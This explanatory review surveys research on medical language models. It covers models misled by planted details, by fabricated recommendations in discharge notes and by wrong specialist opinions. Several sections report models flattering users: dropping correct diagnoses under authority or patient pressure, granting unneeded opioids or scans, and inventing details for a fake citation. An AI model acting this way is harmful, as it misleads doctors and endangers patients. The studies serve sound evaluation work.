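The researchers wrote 100 short cases in which a common condition was the most probable diagnosis. They then wrote a second version of each, adding one detail, such as travel, work or family history, that suggested a rarer condition they judged to be still less probable. Both versions offered the same four diagnoses and asked for the most probable one. Forty-seven clinicians, including eight medical students, each answered 24 questions, half of them with the added detail. The clinicians' questions came from 21 of the cases, while 22 models answered all 100.

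On the 21 shared cases, clinicians and models almost never chose the rarer condition without the detail (2.0% and 1.4% of answers). With the detail, clinicians chose the rarer condition in 27.8% of answers and models in 84.9%. Clinicians' accuracy fell from 86.3% to 54.6%, and models' from 90.9% to 12.4%. The three strongest models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better than the rest but still chose the rarer condition 59.4% of the time. Every model chose it more often than the clinicians did.

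An answer counted as wrong here may still be reasonable medicine, as the researchers' example shows. A 22-year-old man has had fever, cough and aching muscles for five days, and the expected answer is an ordinary respiratory infection. An added detail, that he came back from Nigeria about a week ago, makes malaria a tempting answer.

Even if a respiratory infection remains more likely, a careful doctor would have to rule out malaria, because it can kill if untreated and a blood test can detect it. The question did not allow an answer such as "probably a virus, but test for malaria today". A model earned the point only by picking the virus, although picking malaria might have served the patient better. In a real consultation, the doctor would more likely ask the model for a list of possible diagnoses, which could include both.

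Some evidence suggests that caution did not drive the models' choices. The team searched a sample of the models' explanations for language about risk and about how common a condition is. Under the ordinary instruction, only 2.6% of explanations in the cases with the added detail used language about risk, slightly fewer than in the cases without it. They also referred less often to how common a condition is. A word search is crude, and an explanation may not reflect how a model arrived at its answer. Still, the models seem to have presented the rarer condition as the most likely one, which would mislead a doctor who wanted to know what was probable.

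The detail also had a much bigger effect in the 21 shared cases than in the other 79. Across all 100 cases, the main panel of 20 models chose the rarer condition in 23.1% of answers without the detail and 57.9% with it. In the 79 cases alone, the models already chose it in roughly 29% of answers without the detail, and adding the detail raised that to roughly 50%.

Without the added detail, the three strongest models matched the answer key in 99.1% of answers to the 21 cases that the clinicians also saw, but in only 65.2% across all 100 cases. The key may be more debatable for the other 79 cases, whose answers nobody outside the research team has confirmed. The comparison between clinicians and models is still fair on the cases they shared, but 84.9% is a poor estimate of how often an added detail would mislead a model in general.

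The researchers also switched reasoning off in every model that had it, so that all the models would answer under the same conditions. This makes the models easier to compare, but the results are less relevant to a doctor whose tool uses reasoning. Lopez and colleagues found that GPT-5's losses were smaller with reasoning on, which suggests that some of these models might have done better with it, though Claude Sonnet 4.5's results give reason to doubt this.

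The latest models have been only partly tested. The newest models in Lopez and colleagues' experiment were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and the Gemini 3 models, so it doesn't show how far a doctor's list would steer Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experiment on added details did include those three, but without their reasoning modes. Neither experiment included any model released after June 2026.

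The team repeated the test with two other instructions. In one, they told the models to prioritize common causes and the whole presentation, and to treat vivid details as decisive only if they materially changed the probability. In the other, they told the models to avoid missing rare or serious diseases. The table shows how often models chose the rarer condition across all 100 cases when the detail was present.

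| Instruction to the model | Main panel of 20 models | Three strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the most probable diagnosis | 57.9% | 50.7% |
| Prioritize common causes | 35.1% | 25.6% |
| Avoid missing rare or serious disease | 75.1% | 73.5% |

Asking the three strongest models for common causes raised their accuracy in these cases from 44.7% to 68.5%, and Claude Opus 4.8 improved most. However, the instruction listed travel, animal exposure, family history and occupation as examples of details to discount. The researchers had planted these kinds of detail, so the instruction nearly gave away what was misleading in the cases. Using it routinely in a clinic could be dangerous, because travel should count when diagnosing a traveller's fever.

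Telling models to look out for serious disease made them choose the rarer condition far more often, even when nothing in the case pointed to it. In the main panel, the rarer condition's share of diagnoses in such cases rose from 23.1% to 48.1%. A hidden instruction from the tool's maker could therefore change the leading diagnosis as much as a detail in the patient's history.

### False statements in pasted notes

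Doctors also give models text that other people wrote, and errors in that text can carry over into the model's answer. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study of this problem that Omar, Nadkarni and others published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. The researchers took real hospital discharge summaries, which record a patient's stay and the plan for care afterwards, and inserted one fabricated recommendation into each. They also tested models on health myths from Reddit and 300 short scenarios written by physicians.

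One of the altered notes included advice that patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus drink cold milk. Several models accepted this as ordinary guidance. According to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026), the models accepted false information in about 32% of cases overall, almost 47% when it appeared in a discharge note and 9% when it came from Reddit. Mount Sinai reports that the study covered nine models and more than a million prompts, while Reuters reports 20 models and the University of Nebraska Medical Center reports 20 models and 3.4 million prompts.

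Eyal Klang, one of the study's leaders, concluded that the way a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The gap between 47% and 9% cannot establish that alone, because the false claims also differed. Common health myths often appear next to corrections, which the models' training data may have included, but the data could not have included corrections to recommendations that the researchers had just invented.

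Reuters reports on a study in which models were more likely to agree with a false recommendation when the user claimed to be a senior clinician who endorsed it. A junior doctor who writes "my consultant thinks this is muscular" may unintentionally have a similar effect, although the study did not test suspected diagnoses.

Most of what discharge notes contain is true, so trusting them is usually sensible, and a human colleague would not recheck every line either. But a doctor who pastes in the whole record to avoid leaving anything out also passes on its errors. If an earlier colleague wrote "chest wall pain, no cardiac cause", the model may give that conclusion more weight than the measurements justify.

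### Wrong opinions about images

In early tests, models often adopted a user's wrong opinion even when they had the medical image to inspect. *EchoBench* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave 24 models 2,122 medical images with multiple-choice questions and a wrong opinion from a supposed patient, student or physician. GPT-4.1 gave the user's wrong answer 59% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 46%.

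Those rates probably exaggerate the opinion's influence. The researchers kept only prompts that had misled models in preliminary trials. They also counted every answer that matched the user's, including any that the model would have given without the opinion. Lopez and colleagues avoided this second problem by subtracting the existing overlap.

In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026) used newer models and included a neutral version of every case. They wrote 100 cases with an image, such as an X-ray of the jaw, and 100 described only in words. Five models, including ChatGPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, named the most likely diagnosis for each. One version of the prompt added that the finding was thought to be associated with a particular wrong diagnosis, and another attributed the same wrong diagnosis to a specialist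 radiologist.

Both additions lowered accuracy in all five models. The specialist's supposed opinion lowered it more, cutting the average from 58.8% to 35.5%. Since the wrong diagnosis was the same in both conditions, the extra drop presumably came from the specialist's authority. Gemini 3 had the best score on the neutral prompts, 65.0%, and fell to half of that. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 15.5 points, the least of the five. Overall, models were no more resistant when they had an image than when they had only a description.

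A specialist's opinion is also evidence. A model that was right only 58.8% of the time could often improve by deferring to a radiologist who has looked at the X-ray. The experiment made the radiologist wrong in every case, so all deference counted as error. The drop in accuracy therefore shows how strongly an opinion can influence the model's answer, but not how often deference would hurt patients. Deference is still a problem for a doctor who wants an independent reading, even when the opinion is right, because the model's agreement then adds no new evidence.

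The setting was also narrow. The researchers asked each model each question once, in Turkish, with reasoning modes off, and took 80 of the 100 images from textbooks. A single run can't show whether the opinion changed a particular answer or the answer would have varied anyway, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall of 23 points across 1,000 pairs of answers.

The models also rated their confidence from 0 to 100, but these ratings were of little use for spotting wrong answers. Average confidence fell from 89.6 to 76.7 when the prompt cited the radiologist's misleading opinion, a much smaller drop than the one in accuracy. With that opinion in the prompt, the models were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Even on the neutral prompts, their confidence was only about 3.5 points higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones.

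## What happens when the doctor disputes the answer

When a doctor disputes the model's first answer, the model should keep that answer if it is right and change it if the doctor's diagnosis is right. Lopez and colleagues measured how often each happens. Corrigibility is the share of initially wrong answers that the model changes to the right diagnosis after the doctor argues for it. Resilience is the share of initially right answers that the model keeps after the doctor argues for a wrong one.

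A useful model changes its answer much more often when it is wrong than when it is right, so neither corrigibility nor resilience alone shows whether a model is useful. A model that changed its answer after every objection would have perfect corrigibility but no resilience, and it would always end up repeating the doctor's opinion. One that never changed its answer would have the opposite scores, and arguing with it would never correct a mistake.

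### The challenge experiment

The researchers continued conversations in which the doctor had already shared an expert's reasoning and the right diagnosis was on the model's list. They asked the model to choose the most likely diagnosis and justify it. A simulated doctor then disputed the choice, arguing for the right diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, and otherwise for a wrong one that had been hard to dismiss in the published case discussion. Either way, the doctor gave five reasons that fitted the facts of the case.

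The table shows how often four of the eight models changed their answer. The row for GPT-5 with reasoning gives ranges because it covers several reasoning settings. The last column applies the rates to 200 hypothetical disputes, with the doctor right in 100 and the model in the other 100. A program that always switched to the doctor's answer, or never did, would be right in 100 of the 200.

| Model | Wrong model changes to the right diagnosis | Right model changes to the wrong diagnosis | Right at the end of 200 disputes |
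|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% | 103 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 100.0% | 99.6% | 100 |
| Qwen3 without reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% | 119 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 141 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26.3–27.5% | 5.6–7.3% | about 120 |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 105 |

GPT-4o switched to the doctor's answer almost every time. GPT-5 with reasoning rarely changed its answer. It kept the right diagnosis in more than 92% of runs, but it also rejected the correct argument almost three-quarters of the time. Without reasoning, GPT-5 accepted nearly half of the wrong arguments but still did best in the last column because it also accepted most of the correct ones.

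That ranking depends on how often the doctor is right. If the doctor were right in nine out of ten disputes, GPT-4o would end up right in about 90% of all disputes and GPT-5 with reasoning in about a third. If the doctor were wrong in nine out of ten, GPT-4o would end up right in about 13% and GPT-5 with reasoning in about 87%. A compliant model therefore does little harm to an expert, who needs it less, and the most harm to a doctor who is often mistaken.

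The two rates also come from different cases. A model is more likely to choose the wrong answer in a confusing case, and it may also change its answer more readily there, so part of the gap between the columns may reflect the difficulty of the cases rather than the merits of the arguments. The simulated doctor's arguments were also short and polished. Lopez and colleagues expect real ones to be messier, which could make it harder to correct a model that is wrong.

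### Reasons and bare assertions

In 20 of the 21 configurations, the model agreed more often when the doctor suggested a plausible wrong diagnosis than when the doctor suggested one that the findings contradicted or one that only an inexperienced doctor would consider. GPT-4o followed this pattern too, but it still accepted 78.5% of the suggestions that only an inexperienced doctor would make.

The researchers then repeated the plausible challenge without the five reasons, so that the doctor simply asserted the wrong diagnosis. GPT-5 without reasoning gave way much less often, in 16.5% of runs instead of 45.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way more often, in 73.9% of runs instead of 42.9%. Claude Opus 4.5 also gave way more often (44.2% instead of 33.9%), but this difference disappeared at its larger reasoning settings.

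Lopez and colleagues suggest that these Claude models may examine an argument when given one but treat a bare assertion as an authoritative clinical judgment. Their experiment could not test that explanation. If the pattern holds in practice, it is a problem because a busy doctor is more likely to type "No, it's muscular" than to give five reasons.

*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in five other models that hospitals could run on their own computers. In 1.2 million trials, the models answered 500 consumer health questions, and a simulated user made a false claim, which a physician had checked for plausibility. The claim came with the question in half of the trials, and in the other half it challenged an answer the model had already given. The researchers kept only the challenge trials in which the model's first answer was right.

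When the user challenged an answer without offering support, the models agreed with the user's claim 8.7% of the time. The rate fell to 6.6% when the user cited an invented article, and to 5.7% when the user cited invented guidelines. When the user included the claim in the question, citing invented sources raised the rate from 2.0% to as much as 3.1%.

One possible reason is that the models examined sources more closely after they had given an answer. Sentences assessing the user's claim or credibility made up 24.1% of the written reasoning of two of the models when the user challenged an answer by citing sources, and 18.2% when the sources came with the question. But written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer. The sources were fake, whereas the doctor's reasons in the experiment by Lopez and colleagues fitted the case, so the two results may have different causes.

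The models gave in more often to a later challenge (7.0%) than to a claim in the first prompt (2.5%). The choice of questions probably doesn't explain this, since the researchers had removed those that a model got wrong before the challenge. But Ping and colleagues note that SycEval, an earlier benchmark using the same collection of questions, found the reverse. So it is uncertain whether a doctor does more damage by mentioning a wrong suspicion at the start or by insisting on it later.

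### Rank and persistence

Ping and colleagues also varied the user's stated role. The models gave in to 9.0% of challenges when the user claimed to be a physician, against 5.1% when a layperson made the same false claim. Some deference to physicians is reasonable, because they are more often right about medicine. But the models also gave in more often to medical students (8.2%) than to nurses (5.8%), and expertise can hardly justify that difference. The models still gave in to 6.3% of challenges when the hidden instructions contained the verified answer, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the failures either.

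Pressure from a senior doctor had a far larger effect on GPT-4o in *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, by Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026). They gave nine models 800 medical questions and, for each model, kept only the questions it answered correctly. A simulated user then pressed the model for three rounds without adding any evidence. The table shows how often GPT-4o had abandoned its correct answer by the third round.

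| Kind of pressure | Right answers abandoned by GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Repeated requests to check the answer | 16.2% |
| Claims that a wrong alternative was safer | 58.1% |
| A plausible but false physiological argument | 63.1% |
| Disagreement from a "Chief of Medicine" | 96.2% |

Across all four kinds of pressure, GPT-4o kept about 42% of its right answers, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 each kept more than 85%. Medical training made little difference, and HuatuoGPT-o1, a small model tuned for medicine, kept about 7%.

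These rates are much higher than those Ping and colleagues found, but the two tests used different models and questions, and one used a single challenge while the other used three. Neither test measures how often models yield to doctors in general.

It is also unclear how much reasoning protects a model. In the experiment by Lopez and colleagues, GPT-5 and Qwen3 were much firmer with reasoning than without it, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, resisted better than DeepSeek-V3.2. But Claude Opus 4.5 gave way to reasoned arguments more often at its larger reasoning settings (about 43%) than without reasoning (33.9%). *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (Christophe, Abdul and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models frequently rationalized a user's wrong suggestion in their working text when the user claimed authority.

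The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than the amount. Ping and colleagues analyzed the working text of two models. When challenged, these models gave in less than 2% of the time if they spent little of that text re-examining their own answer, and about 77% of the time if they spent more than 40% of it doing so. This is only a correlation, and a model already about to give in may simply produce more text of that kind.

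### The cost of firmness

Xiao and colleagues tried to remove this compliance by retraining a small Llama model on examples of right answers maintained under pressure. The share of right answers the model kept rose from 1.6% to 99.8%.

The researchers then tested whether their training method also made models harder to correct. When a first answer was wrong and the user supplied valid clinical evidence against it, models trained with their method accepted the correction 59.7% of the time. Models trained with an existing method accepted it 98.0% of the time, but they rarely held on to a right answer under pressure. On a combined score for both abilities, the new method scored 90.0% and the existing one 35.7%.

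The combined score favors firmness because the models answered most of the questions correctly at first. But a competent doctor objects mostly when something looks wrong, so the model will be wrong more often in those disputes than in its answers overall. A test that challenges every answer therefore probably undervalues a model's willingness to accept correction.

### Objections from patients

Patients also dispute diagnoses, either directly with a chatbot or through a doctor who passes on their beliefs. Patients may know things about their symptoms that nobody else knows, but their confidence in a particular disease is usually weaker evidence than a doctor's. Results from simulated patients therefore can't stand in for results from doctors.

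Repeated disagreement alone can change a model's diagnosis. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, nine models each listed five possible diagnoses for 1,391 cases. A simulated patient then insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three rounds without adding any symptoms. The models put the patient's suggested condition first in 23.2% of conversations and switched to another new diagnosis in a further 19.5%.

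Another simulated patient voiced only mild doubt and named no condition. The leading diagnosis changed in 65.0% of those conversations, more than with three of the four kinds of patient who named a condition. In most models, a neutral follow-up question changed the diagnosis far less often, so the objection itself seems to have caused most of the changes. GPT-4o was much steadier when Xiao and colleagues only asked it to check its answer. This may be because a request to check is milder than disagreement, or because reordering a list is a smaller step than giving up an exam answer.

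The newer models in the study, tested with reasoning switched off, also changed their answers. When the patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis close to the right one, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its leading diagnosis in 29.5% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 41.5%. Some of those first diagnoses were already wrong, so not every change did harm. On the exam-based cases, each model's accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points.

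Patients also press for tests and treatment. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models play an emergency doctor whose patient kept demanding a brain scan, antibiotics or opioids that the guidelines in the models' instructions advised against. Over ten exchanges, some models never agreed and others always did. Overall, the models agreed to 44.0% of requests for scans and 27.2% of requests for opioids, so they may resist more when the harm is obvious.

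*Evaluating Sycophancy in Frontier Models Using Persona-Driven Challenge* found a lower rate, 7.1%, in five models that included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4. Its simulated users included vulnerable people and authority figures. All 200 vignettes had a unanimously agreed correct treatment, which probably made the right answer easier to defend.

### What a change of mind tells the doctor

Suppose the junior doctor gives the model a full account of the patient with chest pain, including the breathlessness and new ECG changes. The model lists a heart attack first and recommends a troponin test. The doctor replies, "I disagree. He lifted a heavy box yesterday and his chest wall is tender. This is a strain." The model answers, "That's a fair point. Recent lifting and local tenderness make a muscle strain the most likely diagnosis."

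Tenderness does not rule out a heart attack, and a strain does not explain the new ECG changes, yet the reply reads as if the doctor's evidence justified changing the answer. If the patient did have a strain and the ECG had looked the same for years, the model could write the same reply and be right. The doctor sees the same words in both cases and may take them as confirmation.

The rates from the challenge experiment give a rough idea of how informative such a reply is. Suppose again that the doctor and the model are equally likely to be right when they disagree. If GPT-4o gives way, the doctor has about a 51% chance of being right, barely above the 50% before the argument. The chance is about 65% if GPT-5 gives way without reasoning, and about 80% if it does so with reasoning. However, GPT-5 with reasoning gives way in only about one dispute in six, and when it does not, the doctor still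 has about a 44% chance of being right. A doctor is unlikely to know these rates for the tool they are using.

Models can drop even the diagnoses they were most confident in when someone mildly disagrees. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, a neutral question led MedGemma, a medical model, to drop only 1.9% of the diagnoses it had rated most confidently, while mild disagreement led it to drop 26.7%. Llama 3.1 8B dropped 93.5% after mild disagreement.

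A detailed explanation can mislead too. In one example from Ping and colleagues, a user cited an invented article in the first prompt, and the model made up an author and a study method for it. The doctor can at least check whether the new reply accounts for the ECG changes that put the heart attack first. Here it doesn't mention them, so the patient still needs the troponin test.

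## When agreement is taken for confirmation

The junior doctor suspects a muscle strain, enters the case, and gets back a list with muscle strain at the top. With nothing to dispute, most people would feel surer of the diagnosis after reading it. How much surer the doctor should feel depends on how likely a strain seemed before the model replied, how often the model would name a strain if the patient had one, and how often it would do so if the patient didn't. A doctor who misjudges how the model behaves can reason correctly from that misjudgment and still end up far too confident.

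### What agreement is worth

Bayes' rule, a formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a probability, combines the two expectations. Suppose that in cases like this one the doctor's first diagnosis is right 60% of the time. An independent model, which sees the findings but not the doctor's suspicion, agrees in 80% of the cases where the doctor is right and in 20% of those where the doctor is wrong. These are invented figures. The chance that the doctor is right, once the model has agreed, is

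(0.60 × 0.80) / (0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.20) = 0.48 / 0.56 ≈ 86%.

Now suppose the prompt mentions the doctor's suspected diagnosis, and this makes the model more likely to agree. It agrees in 95% of cases when the doctor is right and in 75% when the doctor is wrong. By the same calculation, the probability that the doctor is right when the model agrees is 0.57 / 0.87, or about 66%. The table shows the results for 100 cases.

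| Out of 100 cases | Independent model | Steered model |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right, model agrees | 48 | 57 |
| Doctor wrong, model agrees | 8 | 30 |
| Doctor right, model disagrees | 12 | 3 |
| Doctor wrong, model disagrees | 32 | 10 |
| Chance that the doctor is right after agreement | 86% | 66% |
| Chance that the doctor is right after disagreement | 27% | 23% |

A doctor who mistakes the steered reply for an independent one will feel 86% sure in 87 of the 100 cases but be right in only 57 of those 87.

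The strength of a model's agreement as evidence depends on the ratio between the two rates of agreement. The independent model agrees four times as often when the doctor is right as when the doctor is wrong, and the steered model only about 1.3 times as often. If a model agreed equally often either way, its agreement would be no evidence that the doctor was right, however good its explanation sounded. Because steering varied widely between models in the experiments by Lopez and colleagues, a doctor can't give every tool's agreement the same weight.

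Mistaking steered agreement for independent agreement matters most when the doctor's first diagnosis is often wrong. If that diagnosis is right only 30% of the time, independent agreement raises the chance that it is right to 63%, while steered agreement raises it only to 35%. For a doctor who is right 90% of the time, the figures are 97% and 92%, so the mistake makes little difference.

This can happen even if the doctor is unbiased. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models a reasoner who applies Bayes' rule without error but assumes that the AI draws its examples from the full range of possibilities. If the AI instead picks examples that fit what the reasoner has already suggested, the reasoner grows more confident but gets no closer to the truth. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a similar case, in which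 a user voices an opinion and assumes the chatbot is impartial, but the chatbot sometimes gives the reply most likely to strengthen that opinion. The user can become almost certain of something false. Both results are mathematical and don't measure how often this happens to doctors.

They do show why asking again is a poor check. A doctor who counts two agreeing replies as independent opinions would raise their confidence in the diagnosis from 60% to 86% and then to 96%. But if the suspected diagnosis is still in the conversation, it steers the second reply too, and that reply may add almost no evidence. If the doctor asks what supports a strain, the model might answer that lifting a box can cause one and that a strained chest wall is often tender. Both statements are true, so checking them would not reveal that the model had left out the ECG.

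Leaving the doctor's suspected diagnosis out of the prompt helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the model's answer is independent of the doctor's. If the doctor's summary omits last year's ECG, the model is likely to make the same mistake as the doctor for the same reason. Some cases also look like the wrong disease to almost everyone, and a model trained on doctors' writing may be misled by the same cases. In those cases, even a model that wasn't given the doctor's opinion will agree with a wrong diagnosis more than 20% of the time.

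### Do clinicians favor advice that matches their own view?

Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, gave written cases to mental health professionals and psychology students who knew how to assess and triage patients. Participants received recommendations from a mock AI system, and they trusted the recommendations more and were more inclined to accept them when they matched their own first diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that differed from their judgment.

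Bashkirova and Krpan call this confirmation bias, but some of it follows from Bayes' rule. In the invented example, a diagnosis on which the doctor and an independent model agree is right 86% of the time. When they disagree, the model's diagnosis is right at most 73% of the time, so the doctor should trust it less. Experts' scepticism can also be reasonable. When the model contradicts a doctor who is right 90% of the time overall, the doctor is still right in 69% of those cases and should probably not switch. A doctor who is right 60% of the time overall is right in only 27% of such disagreements. An experiment shows bias only if people give agreement too much weight or disagreement too little.

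When clinicians dismiss AI advice without due consideration because it contradicts their intuition, Health Education England calls it "rejection bias".

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much weight experts give to advice that matches their own judgment. They asked 28 pathology experts, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in tissue images. This routine task can affect treatment, because a genetic test can give a false negative if the sample has too few tumor cells. The participants judged 20 images alone, then judged them again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was an image-recognition network that detected and counted cells, and it made real errors on about half of the images.

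The researchers then looked at cases in which the expert's first and final estimates were both off by more than five percentage points. When the AI's estimate was within 15 points of the expert's first estimate and wrong in the same direction, it had a weight of 0.60 in the final answer, and the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.25. When the AI's estimate was further away, its weight was 0.43 and the expert's was 0.47. Experts were also more confident when the AI's estimate was close to their own, averaging 3.87 on a five-point scale compared with 3.24.

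A pathologist who estimates 40% tumor cells when the true figure is 20% might move most of the way to an AI estimate of 35% and feel reassured. But the comparison probably exaggerates how much more weight experts give to close advice than to distant advice, because the analysis kept only wrong final answers. It dropped any case in which an expert adopted a correct AI estimate that was far from their own, and those experts gave distant advice the most weight. Easier images could also explain the confidence ratings, since they could both bring the two estimates closer together and make the expert surer.

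Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. On these, the experts moved further towards the AI's estimate on average, covering 55% of the distance instead of 49%, although Rosbach and colleagues had expected hurried experts to hold more tightly to their first view. How far they moved also depended slightly less on whether the AI's estimate was close to their own. This could mean that people in a hurry follow the advice whether or not it matches their view, but this second difference was small and may be due to chance. A countdown on each image also differs from the pressure on a ward, which comes from the number of patients waiting.

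Rosbach and colleagues use the term "false confirmation" for a wrong judgment backed by wrong advice. They took it from an earlier experiment by Rosenbacke, in which clinicians assessed the risk of recurring ear infections with an AI's help. Almost none of the physicians revised a wrong decision after the AI agreed with it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all errors. The physicians are hard to blame for that, because an agreeing reply gives no reason to look again.

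The clearest evidence that agreement raises confidence comes from a study of members of the public. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) had 81 people read short descriptions of symptoms, choose one of three diagnoses and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recorded recommendation, supposedly from an AI, and answered again. The recording agreed or disagreed with their choice at random, so its agreement carried no information about the diagnosis.

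Agreement still raised confidence by 0.96 points on average. Disagreement lowered it by only 0.09, but that average combines two groups. People who kept their diagnosis lost 0.36 points of confidence, while those who switched were slightly more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one. Among people who kept their first diagnosis, agreement therefore added well over twice as much confidence as disagreement removed. Disagreement from a reliable adviser should usually change confidence at least as much as agreement does. In the invented example, the independent model's agreement adds 26 points and its disagreement subtracts 33. However, the people who kept their diagnosis when the recording disagreed may have been those with the best reasons to keep it.

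These participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of the trials in which the recording disagreed with them and in 1.2% of those in which it agreed. People can therefore prefer advice that agrees with them and still often defer to advice that doesn't. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues also cite research in which people became more confident after hearing several agreeing opinions, even though the opinions were redundant. A doctor who counts a steered reply as a second opinion makes a similar mistake.

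None of these experiments used a live language model. Bashkirova and Krpan used a mock system, Rosbach and colleagues used an image network, and Röthlingshöfer and colleagues used prepared recordings. The network was not given the experts' estimates, and whether a recording agreed was random, so holding an opinion did not make agreement more likely in either study. A doctor who types a suspicion into a chatbot may lead it to agree and then be reassured by that agreement. No one has yet measured how much confidence doctors gain from agreement they have influenced in this way.

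### What doctors expect of the tool

In the experiments so far, people had formed their own view before they received the advice. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested what happens when the expectation comes from the AI. These are the experiments with wrongly labelled patients mentioned at the start.

Vinas and colleagues used an online survey platform to recruit people who said they worked as doctors. After exclusions, the first experiment had 105 participants and the second had 118, with an average of 13 and 11 years of professional experience respectively. Each participant saw 60 imaginary patients with the invented "Lyndsay syndrome", which could be treated with a drug still under development. An AI had supposedly classified 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor saw the label, decided whether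 to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, the doctor rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

The patients' labels were unrelated to their recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating was 50 for both groups. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was zero.

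| | Experiment 1, "high" | Experiment 1, "low" | Experiment 2, "high" | Experiment 2, "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Doctors' average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In the first experiment, following the label did harm because the drug worked. The average doctor treated about ten fewer patients in the "low" group than in the "high" group, which meant about five fewer recoveries.

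It also changed what the doctors could learn. Judging how well a drug works requires comparing patients who took it with patients who didn't. The average doctor in the first experiment treated 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, and the three left untreated were too few for a useful comparison. That doctor would also have seen about 19 recoveries after treatment in the "high" group and about 12 in the "low" group, because more patients in the first group got the drug. Anyone who counted recoveries without allowing for the number treated would have concluded that the label was right. Consistent with this, doctors who gave the drug to more "low" patients also rated it more effective for them, although the correlation doesn't show which caused which.

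A lack of evidence doesn't fully explain the doctors' error. In the second experiment, the average doctor treated 11 "low" patients and left 19 untreated, and 70% recovered in both sets. The doctors still rated a useless drug 47 on average despite this fair comparison, so the AI's label can't be the whole reason for the error. Vinas and colleagues point to earlier research in which people credited a treatment with recoveries that would have happened anyway, especially when most patients get better. The label accounts for the extra 20 points in the "high" group.

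The doctors may also have had good reason to defer to the AI. They knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them that the AI was experimental or might be wrong. Clinicians learn to depart from established classifications only for a strong reason. Vinas and colleagues accept that their results can't fully distinguish bias from such sensible deference. But they argue that the doctors should have noticed a problem from the recovery rates, and that at least their final ratings should have followed the evidence. Their argument is partly convincing, because a doctor can follow a protocol and still report accurately what happened to the patients.

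The experiments did not test whether doctors take an AI's agreement as confirmation of their first view, because the doctors had no diagnosis of their own for the AI to agree with. No doctor saw the same labels attributed to a human colleague, either. In earlier experiments by the same team, members of the public made the same mistakes with a classification that the researchers had not explicitly attributed to an AI, so the label itself may have mattered more than its source. The label was also only a category. A language model would have given reasons for it, which could have made it more persuasive or given the doctors something to check.

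A doctor who claims to be wary of an AI tool may rely on it as much as an enthusiast does. In their first experiment, Vinas and colleagues asked the doctors about their attitudes to AI and how reliable they had found this one. Neither answer predicted how often the doctors gave the drug. In the experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, participants rated a human-like voice as more trustworthy than a flat, mechanical one, but agreement from either voice raised their confidence by about the same amount. (Whether the voice affected how often they changed their diagnosis is less certain, because they so rarely changed it after agreement.) Vinas and colleagues think that doctors would have taken the outcomes more seriously if the AI had been labelled "experimental", but they did not test this.

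Doctors in a clinic usually have less evidence of outcomes than participants in these experiments, who saw every patient's outcome immediately. If the model lists a muscle strain first and the junior doctor sends the patient home without a troponin test, no result can contradict the model. The patient may go to a different hospital that night. The doctor remembers a consultation in which the model agreed and nothing went wrong, and trusts it a little more the next time.

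### When disagreement helps

People sometimes accept advice that contradicts them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, they saw a language-model tool's answer and the sources it cited, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

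Almost all of that improvement came from disagreements. In 171 decisions the doctor was wrong at first and the tool was right, and the doctors switched to the right answer in 110 of them. In another 48 the doctor was right at first and the tool was wrong, and the doctors gave up the right answer in 17. Across these 219 disagreements, the doctors were right in 48 before they saw the tool's answer and in 141 afterwards. They would have been right in 171 if they had always followed the tool, so on these questions they were somewhat too reluctant to change their minds. They were still better at telling right advice from wrong than if they had always followed it, since they accepted 64% of the right advice and only 35% of the wrong.

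The published figures also imply that in 44 decisions both the doctor and the tool were wrong at first. The doctors corrected none of them. In some of these cases the tool had picked a different wrong answer from the doctor's, so not all were false confirmations. The study had no group that reconsidered the question without the tool, so it could not directly test whether a second look is enough by itself. If it were, the doctors should have corrected at least a few of the 44. But these questions may have been the hardest, and a wrong answer on the screen could have kept the doctors from finding the right one.

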